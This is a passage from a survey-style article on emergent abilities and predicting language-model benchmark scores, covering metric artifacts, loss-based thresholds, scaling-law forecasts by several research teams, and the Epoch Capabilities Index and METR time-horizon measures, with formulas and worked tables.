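Jumps on multiple-choice benchmarks need a different explanation from jumps in arithmetic, because the model makes only one choice per question, so errors cannot compound over several steps. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the score on a question flips from 0 to 1 when the right option becomes more probable than each of the others. With two options, a change in its probability from 0.49 to 0.51 is enough. But a benchmark averages over many questions, so its score jumps only if many of them flip at about the same model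 size. In their simple illustrative model, all questions flip together because every question has the same probability of a right answer at a given model size, but the metric does not explain why real questions would flip together.

They did have direct evidence from LaMDA. They took tasks on which its multiple-choice accuracy jumped and rescored them with the Brier score, which uses all of the model's probabilities, and the jumps disappeared. To compute the Brier score, one squares the difference between the model's probability for each option and the truth, which is 1 for the right option and 0 for the others, then adds up the squares. A perfect score is zero.

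Du, Zeng and colleagues tested this explanation in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) by training more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They plotted test scores against loss instead of size or compute. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, regardless of size. This may help explain why compute thresholds vary so much between model families, although losses are directly comparable only between models with the same training text and tokenizer.

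Scores on eight of Du and colleagues' twelve tests improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, scores stayed at chance until the loss reached about 2.2 and then climbed. These four were MMLU, a Chinese examination called C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of a set of school mathematics problems. The metric alone cannot explain the difference between the groups. RACE, a reading test, has a multiple-choice format similar to MMLU's, but its scores rose from the start. Du and colleagues suspect that the tests in the late group are harder.

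Du and colleagues then rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two smooth metrics, the probability of the right answer and the Brier score. Both began to show real improvement at the same loss as accuracy did. The Brier score had been falling before that point but was still no better than guessing. A model that gives each of four options 25% has a Brier score of 0.75, while one that puts all its probability on a random option averages 1.5. A model can therefore halve its Brier score by spreading its probability more evenly, without getting better at picking the right answer.

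This casts some doubt on the LaMDA result. Wei and colleagues had found that larger LaMDA models gave less extreme probabilities on three multiple-choice tasks. Part of LaMDA's smooth improvement under the Brier score may therefore have come from reduced overconfidence rather than greater knowledge. The probability assigned to the right answer is a cleaner test, because a guesser averages 25% whether confident or not. In the experiment by Du and colleagues, this probability stayed flat and then rose.

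A metric that gives no partial credit therefore cannot fully explain the flat scores on MMLU and C-Eval. Du and colleagues describe a gradual climb after the threshold, which is a bend in the curve rather than a sudden jump. They had no smooth metric for the mathematics problems, where only the final answer counted. The bend is still a problem for forecasters. Du and colleagues trained 28 of their smaller models on up to 500 billion tokens each, and all 28 scored close to chance on all four tests, so a forecaster who had only those models would have had no trend to extend.

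### Jumps made on purpose and jumps in the loss

Schaeffer and colleagues also tested whether their choice of metric could create a jump in image models, where nobody had reported one. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. But the share of images with an error below a fixed cutoff rose abruptly. They did the same with networks that classify handwritten characters. Accuracy on single images rose gradually, but there was an apparent jump when they gave credit only for getting several images in a row right.

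These experiments prove that a metric can make gradual improvement look like a jump, but they don't prove that this happened in language models. Schaeffer and colleagues say that language models may well have emergent abilities and that they doubt only the cases reported so far.

Gu, Lyu and colleagues found a case in which the sudden change appears to be real (*Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, 2025). They invented 320,000 people, gave each a birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer, and mixed their biographies into ordinary web text. They trained models with 14 million to 410 million parameters on this mixture, then asked them to complete sentences about these people. Small models remembered almost nothing, but above a certain size, accuracy climbed quickly to more than 60%.

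The share of biographies in the training text had a similar effect. These are the results for a model with 70 million parameters, averaged over three training runs:

| Biographies as a share of the training text | Facts recalled |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.4% |
| 25% | 0.8% |
| 30% | 7% |
| 35% | 28% |
| 40% | 40% |
| 45% | 58% |

At 20%, Gu and colleagues trained the model 16 times longer, until each biography had appeared about 3,000 times, and it still memorized almost nothing. Their test counted only exact answers, but the same transitions appeared in the validation loss, so the transitions cannot be an artifact of exact-match scoring.

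They explain the jumps by competition for space. A model can store only so much, and it lowers its average loss most by storing whatever is most useful for prediction. Each extra unit of capacity spent on web text is worth less than the one before. Capacity spent on biographies keeps the same value until the model has learned them all, because every fact comes up equally often. While the model is small, web text is the better use of every unit. If the loss on web text falls with capacity M as AM^(−α), biographies become worth learning when

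$$(1-r)\,A\alpha M^{-(\alpha+1)} = r\,p$$

where r is the biographies' share of the training text and p is how often each fact comes up within them. Beyond that size, extra capacity goes to biographies until the model has learned them all.

By the same reasoning, a model might learn more from fewer biographies, because each would then come up more often. Gu and colleagues confirmed this with a model of 410 million parameters. It learned almost none of the biographies when the mixture included the full set of 1.28 million. When they used only 56% of the set, the model recalled about 40% of the facts in the whole set, but at 62.5%, recall fell back to almost nothing.

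These thresholds are sharp but fairly predictable. The formula and the quantization model both imply that the lowest frequency at which a model learns a fact should fall as M^(−(α+1)). From the loss on web text, Gu and colleagues predicted an exponent of 1.28, and they measured 1.15. For a model ten times larger, the predicted threshold would be too low by only about a quarter. They also tested three families of openly released models on questions about people and things with Wikipedia pages. Larger models could generally answer questions about more obscure subjects, again roughly following a power law, although the slope varied between families.

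It is unclear how often this happens in ordinary training. The invented biographies were unusually uniform, so a model would tend to learn them all at the same point. Gu and colleagues expect jumps to be less visible in varied text, where facts differ in difficulty and frequency and models start to learn them at different sizes. They also found similar jumps in two simple skills, calculating the slope of a line and finding the largest of 30 numbers, so the effect is not confined to memorized facts.

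### Probability on the wrong options

The artifact argument seems to imply that forecasters should track a smooth metric instead of accuracy. A year later, its lead author, Rylan Schaeffer, worked with another group to study why this had not made multiple-choice scores predictable. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues tested five model families on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, they measured how closely the model's result tracked training compute.

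They repeated this at each stage of the calculation that produces the score. The calculation begins with the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the right answer, out of everything it could write. An evaluator converts this into a probability, divides it by the total for all the listed options to get the right answer's share, and then marks the question right or wrong. On a set of science questions called ARC Challenge, the logarithm tracked compute closely (a correlation above 0.75) on about 90% of the questions, while the share did so on only about 40%. Converting the shares into a Brier score made little difference, but converting them into accuracy weakened the relationship further.

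Most of the damage on ARC Challenge came from the division, because that step brings in the wrong options. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.4 on a question with four options. It gets the question right if it spreads the other 0.6 evenly over the wrong options, but not if it puts all 0.6 on one of them. Models also tend to give more probability to the wrong options as they grow. If the probability of the right answer rose gradually from 0.10 to 0.30 while that of one wrong answer rose just as smoothly from 0.05 to 0.35, the model could go from right to wrong.

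These results limit how useful the 2023 paper is to a forecaster. The probability of the right answer is fairly predictable, but the score also depends on the probabilities of the wrong answers, which are much less regular. The researchers found that, for any given probability on the right answer, the total on the wrong ones could vary by several orders of magnitude. The Brier score has the same problem because it also includes the wrong answers. The researchers suggest forecasting each wrong answer separately, but they did not show that this works.

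Their correlations probably understate somewhat how predictable the scores are. If a model family almost always gets a question right, accuracy on that question barely correlates with compute, although it is very easy to forecast. The average over thousands of questions can also follow a usable trend even when individual questions are erratic. The researchers argue that errors from the wrong options do not simply cancel out in the average, but correlations for individual questions don't measure how much error remains.

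### Whether a score curve can show emergence at all

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, object that neither side is examining what makes a property emergent. In the science of complex systems, a property is emergent when one can describe and predict a system's behavior without tracking its parts, whether or not the property appears suddenly. Fluid dynamics, for example, uses quantities such as pressure and total mass to predict how water flows, without following each molecule.

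On this definition, a jump in a score is neither necessary for emergence nor enough to establish it. A program can go abruptly from useless to useful when a programmer adds the last missing piece, but nobody would call the result emergent. An internal reorganization of the network would count as evidence of emergence, for example if the network formed a compact representation that it uses for many problems. Krakauer and colleagues discuss a network that was trained only on the moves of the board game Othello and formed an internal picture of the board. They are cautious even about this example, because later work suggested that the picture might be a large collection of separate rules of thumb.

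They also question the popular comparison with phase transitions, such as water freezing. Cooling water changes one quantity, its temperature, while scaling up a model changes its parameters and its training text, both of which are extremely complex.

Much of this disagreement is about the word "emergent", and a forecaster can predict whether the next model will pass a test without settling whether the word applies. Still, the objection applies to anyone who reads a jump as proof that something has changed inside the model, or a smooth curve as proof that nothing has, because two models can have the same score and work quite differently inside.

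### What the artifact argument establishes

The main cases look quite different once the three claims are kept apart:

| Case | Does behavior change gradually? | Does the score rise gradually? | Could smaller models have predicted the score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 on arithmetic | Apparently, though only four models were tested | Not with exact match | Nobody had shown how |
| MMLU in the models of Du and colleagues | Flat at first, then a gradual climb | The same | Not by extending the flat part |
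| Invented biographies | No, the loss jumps too | No | Roughly, from a formula for the threshold |
| ARC Challenge questions | Yes, for the probability of the right answer on most questions | Less regular | Only with the wrong options as well |

The artifact argument is most successful against the inference, which people had drawn from jumps in scores, that the model itself had changed abruptly. The arithmetic and image experiments showed that a hard metric can produce the same curve from a gradual change, so that inference needs separate evidence. Some reported jumps, probably including many in arithmetic, are therefore weak evidence of how suddenly the models improved.

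The argument does not show that behavior always changes gradually. The jumps that Gu and colleagues found in their experiments are the clearest counterexample, because the researchers controlled the training text and the loss jumped along with the score. The MMLU results and the bend in LaMDA's scores on the phonetic alphabet also suggest real changes in the rate of learning. We can't tell from these cases how common abrupt changes are in the largest models, which few outsiders can study at several sizes.

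The case is weakest on forecasting. Schaeffer and colleagues describe performance under smooth metrics as predictable, but they drew their curves after seeing the large models' results and did not use the small models to predict a large one. Even if a smooth metric can be forecast well, a small error in it can become a large error in the score. Suppose a forecaster expects the next model to get 95% of the steps right on a 20-step task, and so predicts a score of 36%. If the model actually gets 93% of the steps right, it will score 23%, and if it gets 97% right, it will score 54%.

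## Predicting a large model's scores from smaller models

A developer planning a large training run has to predict the large model's score from smaller models. Since 2023, several teams have published such predictions, with errors ranging from 0.05% to more than 30 percentage points.

### GPT-4 and the coding problems

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) made this kind of prediction widely known. OpenAI fitted a scaling law, with a term for the minimum achievable loss, to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It used this law to predict GPT-4's final loss on internal company code that was not in the training data. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after the training run began, without using any partial results, and the final loss was very close to the predicted value.

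OpenAI also predicted results on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, from models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. A problem's pass rate is the share of attempts that produce a working program. Averaged over a group of problems, the logarithm of the pass rate roughly followed

$$-\text{mean}\,\ln(\text{pass rate}) = aC^{-b}$$

This formula applies to a task with many steps, where the loss per step falls as a power of compute. If the left side is 0.69, the typical pass rate is 50%. If more compute halves the left side to 0.35, the typical pass rate rises to about 71%.

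OpenAI recorded its predictions for GPT-4 before training ended. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the others into six groups by how well smaller models had done on them. The published chart shows the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very accurate. OpenAI reports that its predictions for the other groups were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group.

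OpenAI's thousandfold extrapolation to GPT-4 is impressive, but it covered only problems that the small models could already solve occasionally. It left out the hardest problems, where an abrupt improvement would matter most. OpenAI also predicted an average of the logarithms of pass rates, not the 67% it published as GPT-4's HumanEval score. Outsiders cannot repeat the prediction because OpenAI did not disclose the model's size, compute or training data.

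Extrapolation would have failed on another task, Hindsight Neglect, which asks whether someone was right to take a bet, given the odds, when the outcome went against those odds. The task came from a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. Accuracy had fallen as OpenAI's earlier models grew, so extrapolation would have predicted a further drop, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

### From compute to task loss, and from task loss to accuracy

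Many developers predict accuracy on multiple-choice benchmarks in two stages. They first fit a scaling law to the task loss of small models and extend it to the large one. Task loss is a model's loss on the text of the correct answer, usually divided by the answer's length. Developers then fit a curve that converts task loss into accuracy. The curve is S-shaped because accuracy stays near chance for weak models and levels off near 100% for very strong ones.

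Here is an example with invented numbers. A developer trains three models with 10^20, 10^21 and 10^22 FLOP and tests them on questions with four options. Their task losses, in bits per byte of answer text, fit

$$L = 0.40 + 0.60\left(\frac{C}{10^{20}}\right)^{-0.155}$$

so ten times more compute removes 30% of the loss above the floor. Their accuracies fit

$$\text{accuracy} = 25\% + \frac{75\%}{1 + e^{12(L - 0.65)}}$$

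The developer can now fill in the last two rows of this table without training those models:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Task loss | Accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 1.00 | 26% | Measured |
| 10^21 | 0.82 | 34% | Measured |
| 10^22 | 0.69 | 53% | Measured |
| 10^23 | 0.61 | 72% | Predicted |
| 10^24 | 0.54 | 84% | Predicted |

If the largest model's task loss is 0.02 higher than predicted, an error of less than 4%, its accuracy will be about 80% instead of 84%.

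The second stage is much more sensitive to noise when all the small models score near chance. Suppose the developer had only the two weakest models, and the weaker one had scored one percentage point higher by luck. With the predicted loss unchanged, an S-curve through those two points would predict a score of 67% for the largest model instead of 84%.

### Llama 3 and the OLMo ladder

Meta used the two-stage method for its largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters and took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's researchers trained small models with up to 10^22 FLOP and extrapolated their task loss on the ARC Challenge science questions to almost 4,000 times as much compute. The resulting score forecast was slightly too low. The researchers do not state the size of the error, and they show the result for only this benchmark.

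Meta fitted the S-curve to its older Llama 2 models as well as the new small ones. The Llama 2 models were stronger but had been trained on different text. Adding them avoids fitting the curve to weak models alone, but a developer can do this only if stronger models already exist. ARC Challenge scores were also easier to predict because GPT-4 had scored 96% a year earlier, and an S-curve is so flat near the ceiling that even a sizeable error in the loss hardly changes the predicted score.

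Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained a "ladder" of 16 small models, with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, to predict how two larger models would score on eight multiple-choice benchmarks. The larger models were the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of the openly released OLMo 2. *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* reports the prediction errors for each benchmark. The whole ladder took less than 1% of the compute of the two larger models, and its largest run took about 0.5% of the compute of the 13-billion-parameter model.

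The forecasts for both models were within two points of the actual scores on four benchmarks, including MMLU. Across all eight benchmarks, the average error was about four points. The forecasts for ARC Challenge were the worst, at about 17% below the actual scores. When the researchers skipped the task loss and fitted accuracy directly to model size and data, the average error exceeded 30 points.

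The MMLU forecast was for scores based on the probabilities that a model gives to the full text of each answer. Developers usually publish scores from a different format, in which the prompt lists the options and the model picks a letter. Models cannot do this until they have several billion parameters, so the ladder models were too small for that format.

The task loss also leaves out the wrong options, which Schaeffer and colleagues had blamed for making multiple-choice accuracy unpredictable. Bhagia and colleagues tried a loss that includes them. It improved some forecasts but raised the MMLU forecast error for the larger model from under 1% of the score to 20%. Using the loss on general web text instead cut the ARC Challenge error for the smaller model from 17% to 1.4% but made the MMLU forecasts worse.

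A developer can check for one warning sign in advance. When a small model's task loss fluctuated a lot across its last ten checkpoints, the accuracy forecast for the large model tended to be poor. The correlation between fluctuation and forecast error was 0.82. The main set of eight benchmarks already excluded two especially noisy ones, so the average error describes tests that the researchers had some reason to expect would be predictable.

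### Sampling a small model 100,000 times

Repeated attempts can reveal success rates too low to show up in an ordinary test score. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) presents PassUntil, a forecasting method based on this idea. The evaluator samples answers to a problem until one or two pass, then divides the number of passes by the number of attempts. If a model kept failing, the researchers stopped after about 100,000 attempts.

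They trained two series of models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters, using mostly code for one and a broader mixture for the other. Some of the small models had success rates of around one in 100,000, and these rates improved steadily with size. If the loss on each token of an answer falls as the same power of the number of parameters N, the success rate should follow

$$P = e^{-cN^{-\alpha}}$$

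which has the same form as OpenAI's law for HumanEval. The researchers fitted it to models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and predicted the success rates of the largest. They did this with one curve for the whole test and again with a separate curve for each problem, using the loss on the reference answers to help with problems that the small models almost never solved:

| Test | Actual success rate | Predicted with one curve | Predicted with a curve for each problem |
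|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, first series | 5.990% | 6.550% | 5.987% |
| HumanEval, second series | 4.28% | 5.19% | 4.40% |
| Date Understanding | 0.346% | 0.377% | 0.352% |
| Emoji Movie | 0.261% | 0.238% | 0.311% |

Separate curves usually help because a small model may already solve the easy problems reliably while still failing on the hard ones. The paper's best-known result, an error of 0.05% of the score, comes from the first row and is the smallest of the four errors. On Emoji Movie, where the model must name a film from a row of emoji, the error was 19%.

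Emoji Movie is a standard example of an emergent ability, so even a rough forecast from models that would normally score zero is useful. But the method was used to forecast only a short way ahead. The largest model had 1.6 times as many parameters as the next largest and, because the training text grew in proportion, used about two and a half times the compute. The method also fails on multiple-choice tests, where lucky guesses hide such small success rates.

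Hu and colleagues tested eight tasks in which a model has to pick up an unusual pattern from examples in the prompt. On five of them, the success rate rose faster than the formula allows. On the other three, the smallest models failed even after 100,000 attempts, leaving too little data to judge.

The researchers suggest that the acceleration occurs because a model may contain two mechanisms for the same task, one of which starts out worse but improves faster with size. The need to get many steps right cannot explain the acceleration. They proved that if success on each step follows the formula, success on the whole task rises more slowly than the formula predicts, because the slowest-improving step eventually limits it. A curve based on two mechanisms fits the results better, though it has more adjustable constants, and each task had only 20 questions. If the two-mechanism explanation is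 right, the small models' success rates reflect a mechanism that larger models no longer depend on, and a forecast based on those rates will be too low.

### Fine-tuning a weak model on the task

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, used fine-tuning as another way to get information from models that score at chance. Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on examples of one task. A model that fails when it sees a few examples in its prompt may succeed after fine-tuning on thousands. They found that fine-tuned models also stay at chance up to some level of ability and then improve, but the improvement begins in weaker models than it does with prompting. The more fine-tuning examples there are, the weaker the models in which it begins.

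They measured ability by the loss on ordinary text and described a model's score as

$$\text{score} = A\,\max(E - L,\, 0) + B$$

where L is the loss, B is the score from guessing, and E is the loss at which the score starts to rise. They then modelled how E changes with the number of fine-tuning examples D:

$$E(D) = k(\log D)^{\alpha} + c$$

They extended this curve down to the handful of examples in a normal prompt to predict when an ordinary model would succeed without fine-tuning. Suppose, with invented numbers, that scores start to rise at a loss of 2.40 with 4,000 examples, 2.30 with 1,000 and 2.20 with 250. If each fourfold cut in examples continues to lower the threshold by 0.10, the threshold for five examples would be about 1.92.

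Snell and colleagues tested the method on MMLU, a set of school mathematics problems called GSM8K, and two language benchmarks. They used checkpoints from the training of OpenLLaMA, a family of open models, and knew the true thresholds from stronger models. The predictions were within 0.1 nats of these on all four benchmarks, and often much closer. In some cases, the method worked with models trained with a quarter of the compute needed to beat chance.

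An error of 0.1 nats could misplace the threshold by nearly a factor of ten in compute, because on the corrected Chinchilla fit the loss falls by only about 0.11 nats between 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP. The method predicts only where scores begin to rise, not how high they will go. Unlike PassUntil, it works on multiple-choice tests, and it gives a forecaster something to extrapolate when every available model scores at chance.

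### How many tasks follow a predictable curve

Most of these teams tested their methods on a few benchmarks they chose themselves. Lourie and colleagues took their whole set of 46 tasks from an earlier team and found predictable improvement on only 18 (39%). They counted a task as predictable if its score lay close to a straight line after they applied a simple transformation to the loss.

They sorted the other 28 tasks into five patterns. Under "inverse" scaling, scores got worse as the loss improved, and under "nonmonotonic" scaling, they changed direction. Scores on "noisy" tasks were too scattered for a useful fit, and scores on "trendless" tasks showed no clear direction. Under "breakthrough" scaling, scores followed an S-curve, staying low before they climbed.

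The 39% figure depends partly on this definition. A breakthrough task counts as a failure because its scores don't fit a straight line, but the two-stage method is designed for S-curves and might predict those scores well if some of the small models' scores had already begun to rise. A task can also appear to have no trend because the models tested were too similar. The count is a poor estimate of how many tasks the best available method could predict.

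Compute or average loss may also fail to predict a score because models are trained on different text. Ge, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Capability Salience Vector*, trained two series of models with the same architecture on the same sources of text, mixed in different proportions. With equal compute, the two series scored differently on some benchmarks. Models with the same average loss can also score differently, because the average counts every token equally, including tokens that have little to do with the task. Ge and colleagues improved their predictions by learning how much weight to give each token.

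### Predicting accuracy directly

In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Apple argue that the intermediate loss does more harm than good. They fitted accuracy directly to compute with

$$-\ln Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

where Q is the accuracy, rescaled on multiple-choice tests so that guessing counts as zero. OpenAI had used nearly the same formula for pass rates on HumanEval. The Apple team trained models with up to 17 billion parameters, fitted the formula to runs of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP, and predicted runs with up to 6.7 times more compute.

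In Krajewski and colleagues' comparison, the direct formula had an average error of about 2% of the score, against more than 6% for two versions of the two-stage method. The two-stage curves often fitted the small models better but predicted the large ones worse. The researchers attribute this to errors in the predicted loss that grow when the S-curve converts them into accuracy. Across 12 individual benchmarks, the direct formula's average error was higher, at 4.7% of the score, or two percentage points. The largest error was 5.6 points, on GSM8K.

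The formula can extrapolate a score only after it has begun to rise, so it cannot predict when a flat score will start to improve. The Apple team fitted it only to runs that scored at least five points above chance, and found that predictions were unreliable below a certain amount of compute, which differed between tasks. When they trained models on general web text alone, scores on code and mathematics stayed near chance.

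### Predicting the rest of a training run

Two teams published methods in 2026 for predicting the outcome of a training run already under way. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues replaced the fitted formula with a small neural network, which they trained on 144 public training runs to learn the different shapes of score curves. For a new run, the network takes the scores from the first 20% of training and the probabilities that the new model gives to 256,000 tokens of ordinary text, and predicts the scores for the remaining 80%.

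The network's average error over 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, against 3.56 for logistic curves, the usual S-shaped fit, even though the researchers gave the logistic curves the advantage of knowing the true future loss. The network also worked on tasks and model families absent from its training data. Its uncertainty estimates were reasonable, since 77.6% of actual scores fell inside ranges meant to contain 80%. About nine tenths of the improvement over logistic curves came from learning the shapes of score curves, and the rest came from the token probabilities.

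The errors are small partly because the scores varied little. On MMLU, always predicting the average score from the training data gave an error of 3.9 points, compared with 3.6 for logistic curves and 2.0 for the network. An error of two points is good, but it would be more impressive on a benchmark where scores were rising from 30% to 80%.

Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, looked for a better signal than average loss. They ran a model on solutions written by an expert or a stronger AI model and measured how well it predicted each token. A model that cannot solve a problem may still predict the right next step when given the solution so far. They built 80 measures of this kind, such as how often the expert's token was among the model's top five choices, with extra weight on certain tokens.

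The paper tested these measures on OLMo-3-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model with many public checkpoints. It fitted curves to the first 80,000 training steps and used them to predict scores at 1.4 million steps, about 18 times as many. Over ten multiple-choice benchmarks, the average error was 2.4 points, against 5.9 for a curve based on loss and 5.5 for one based on compute. The new measures gave the best prediction on only five of the ten benchmarks, but they avoided the errors of ten points or more that the other methods sometimes made. The test covered only one training run, so we can't tell how well the method would work for a larger model.

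### Why the results can all be true

These teams predicted different things over very different distances:

| Forecast | What it predicted | Furthest extrapolation in compute | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Average log pass rate on groups of HumanEval problems | At least 1,000 times | Small, no figure given |
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | Accuracy on ARC Challenge | Almost 4,000 times | Small, no figure given |
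| Bhagia and colleagues | Accuracy on eight multiple-choice tests | About 200 times | 4 points on average |
| Hu, Liu and colleagues | Success rates on three tests | About 2.5 times | 0.05% to 19% of the score |
| Snell and colleagues | Loss at which scores start to rise | 4 times | Up to 0.1 nats |
| Krajewski and colleagues | Accuracy on 12 tests | 6.7 times | 2 points on average |
| Hu, Pan and colleagues | Later accuracy in the same run, 66 tasks | 5 times | 2 points on average |
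| Patel and colleagues | Later accuracy in the same run, 10 tests | 18 times | 2.4 points on average |

The choice of tasks explains much of the apparent conflict with the 39% finding. Bhagia and colleagues left out noisy benchmarks, and Krajewski and colleagues left out models that scored close to chance. Lourie and colleagues kept all 46 tasks, including ones on which scores hardly moved or got worse. A developer can get good forecasts on suitable benchmarks even if scores on most benchmarks are hard to predict.

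A direct fit failed badly for Bhagia and colleagues but beat the two-stage method at Apple, which may be because Apple fitted larger runs and extrapolated less far. Apple's largest fitting run used about three times the compute of the largest ladder model, and Apple extrapolated by a factor of less than seven, compared with 200 for Bhagia and colleagues. The two teams also trained on different text and may have used different formulas. Nobody has shown that Apple's direct formula would still beat the two-stage method when extrapolating by a factor of 200.

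An average over many tasks can be easier to forecast than a single task. The team that first used the 46 tasks had reported that average error over many tasks followed the loss closely, but Lourie and colleagues found that most of the individual tasks did not. Both can be true because unrelated forecast errors tend to cancel in an average. If 46 forecasts are each typically wrong by five points, the design-effect formula gives their average a typical error of only 0.7 points when the errors are independent. The typical error rises to about 2.8 points when the errors have a correlation of 0.3, perhaps because the large model learned from a different mixture of text. A forecast of the average is often enough for a developer choosing between two training recipes, but not for someone worried about one dangerous ability.

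### Post-training and long tasks

Nearly all these forecasts predict a model's scores after pretraining but before post-training. Leaving out post-training mattered less in 2023 than it does now. OpenAI found that GPT-4 did equally well on multiple-choice exam questions, on average, before and after post-training.

A small model's gain from later training may also be a poor guide to a large model's gain. Meta tried ending pre-training with a small amount of high-quality data that included the training problems for GSM8K. This raised the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3's score by 24% but made almost no difference to the 405-billion-parameter model, which could already solve such problems. Adding the small model's gain to the large model's forecast would have made the forecast far too high.

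Patel and colleagues tested their measures on post-training, using checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B-Think, the reasoning version of the same model, and five difficult benchmarks in mathematics, science, programming and general knowledge. They extrapolated the measures from the earlier checkpoints to nearly twice the training compute, with an average error of about 4% of each measure's range. The measures tracked accuracy well at these checkpoints, with an average rank correlation of 0.84. But they extrapolated the measures and not the benchmark scores, so they did not show that a developer could predict how many points further reinforcement learning would add.

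None of these teams tested long agent tasks, in which a model might spend hours using tools and correcting its mistakes. The two-stage method needs a correct answer whose probability it can measure, but an agent can complete a software project in many ways, and its next step depends on how its tools respond. PassUntil needs only a test for success, so it could work in principle. But at ten minutes each, 100,000 attempts at a single task would take almost two years of running time.

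## Score records over time: trend lines, breaks and saturation

A developer can train small models to predict a large one, but everyone else has to work from the scores of finished models. These public records cover many developers and several years. They include the effects of better data, post-training and tools but don't separate them, so a forecaster who extends a trend has to assume that these causes together will keep producing progress at the same rate. A single benchmark rarely lasts long enough to show a trend, because leading models soon reach its ceiling.

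### Many benchmarks on one scale

The research group Epoch AI gets around the short life of benchmarks by joining many of them together. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) drew on 41 benchmarks in mid-2026. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. A model's expected score on a benchmark is

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha(C - D)}}$$

This is item response theory again, with a slope added. A model should score 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope determines how fast scores change around that point. Epoch AI compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. A model with an ECI of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while one with an ECI of 150 should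 score 59% and 72%. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML but only 13 on ARC-AGI, so ARC-AGI separates similar models better but over a much narrower range.

Models tested on more than one benchmark make it possible to place those benchmarks on the same scale. Suppose a hypothetical old and new benchmark both have a slope of 0.1, and a model scores 73% on the old one and 27% on the new one. Its log-odds are +1 and −1, so it is 10 points above the old benchmark's difficulty and 10 points below the new one's. The new benchmark is therefore 20 points harder. If a later model scores 88% on the new benchmark, it is 20 points above that benchmark's difficulty and 40 points above the old one's. It should score about 98% on the old benchmark, which could hardly distinguish it from an even better model.

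Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the scores alone, without release dates or training compute. It includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, since scores near either end carry little information. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 to fix the scale.

A ten-point gain on the index multiplies the odds of success by about 2.2 on WeirdML and by about 8 on ARC-AGI, so its practical meaning depends on the benchmark. The index also hides differences in models' strengths. It is useful to forecasters because the series can continue after individual benchmarks reach their ceilings, provided that someone keeps adding harder benchmarks and testing the same models on the old and new ones.

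### Measuring difficulty in human time

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI agents, uses a related method with more intuitive units. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it first pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. METR then runs an AI agent on each task, usually six times, and fits a curve for the agent's probability of success p on a task of length t:

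$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = a - b\log_2 t$$

Each doubling of task length lowers the log-odds of success by b. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the log-odds are zero, which is 2^(a/b). At the 80% horizon, the log-odds are 1.39. If b is 0.6, a value invented for illustration, the 80% horizon is about a fifth of the 50% horizon. An agent with a 50% horizon of five hours would then have an 80% horizon of about one hour.

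The horizon measures how difficult a task an agent can do, though people often take it to be the time the agent can work by itself. When agents succeed, they usually finish much faster than people. The 50% success rate is an average over very different tasks. METR estimated GPT-5's horizon at about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

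METR's curve has the same form as the ECI formula, except that it uses the logarithm of the time a task takes humans instead of an estimated difficulty. A steady rise in ability therefore appears as exponential growth in the horizon, if every doubling of task length makes tasks harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested that condition with METR's results for 26 models on 228 tasks. They let difficulty for AI rise with human time along a curve of any shape, and this curve predicted results on held-out tasks better than METR's straight line did.

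Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty rises almost linearly with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rises. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon therefore took much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This may explain part of the apparent acceleration in 2024, because the best models were crossing that flat region around then. It cannot explain the horizon's growth since then, from about an hour to more than a day.

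### From seven months to less than four

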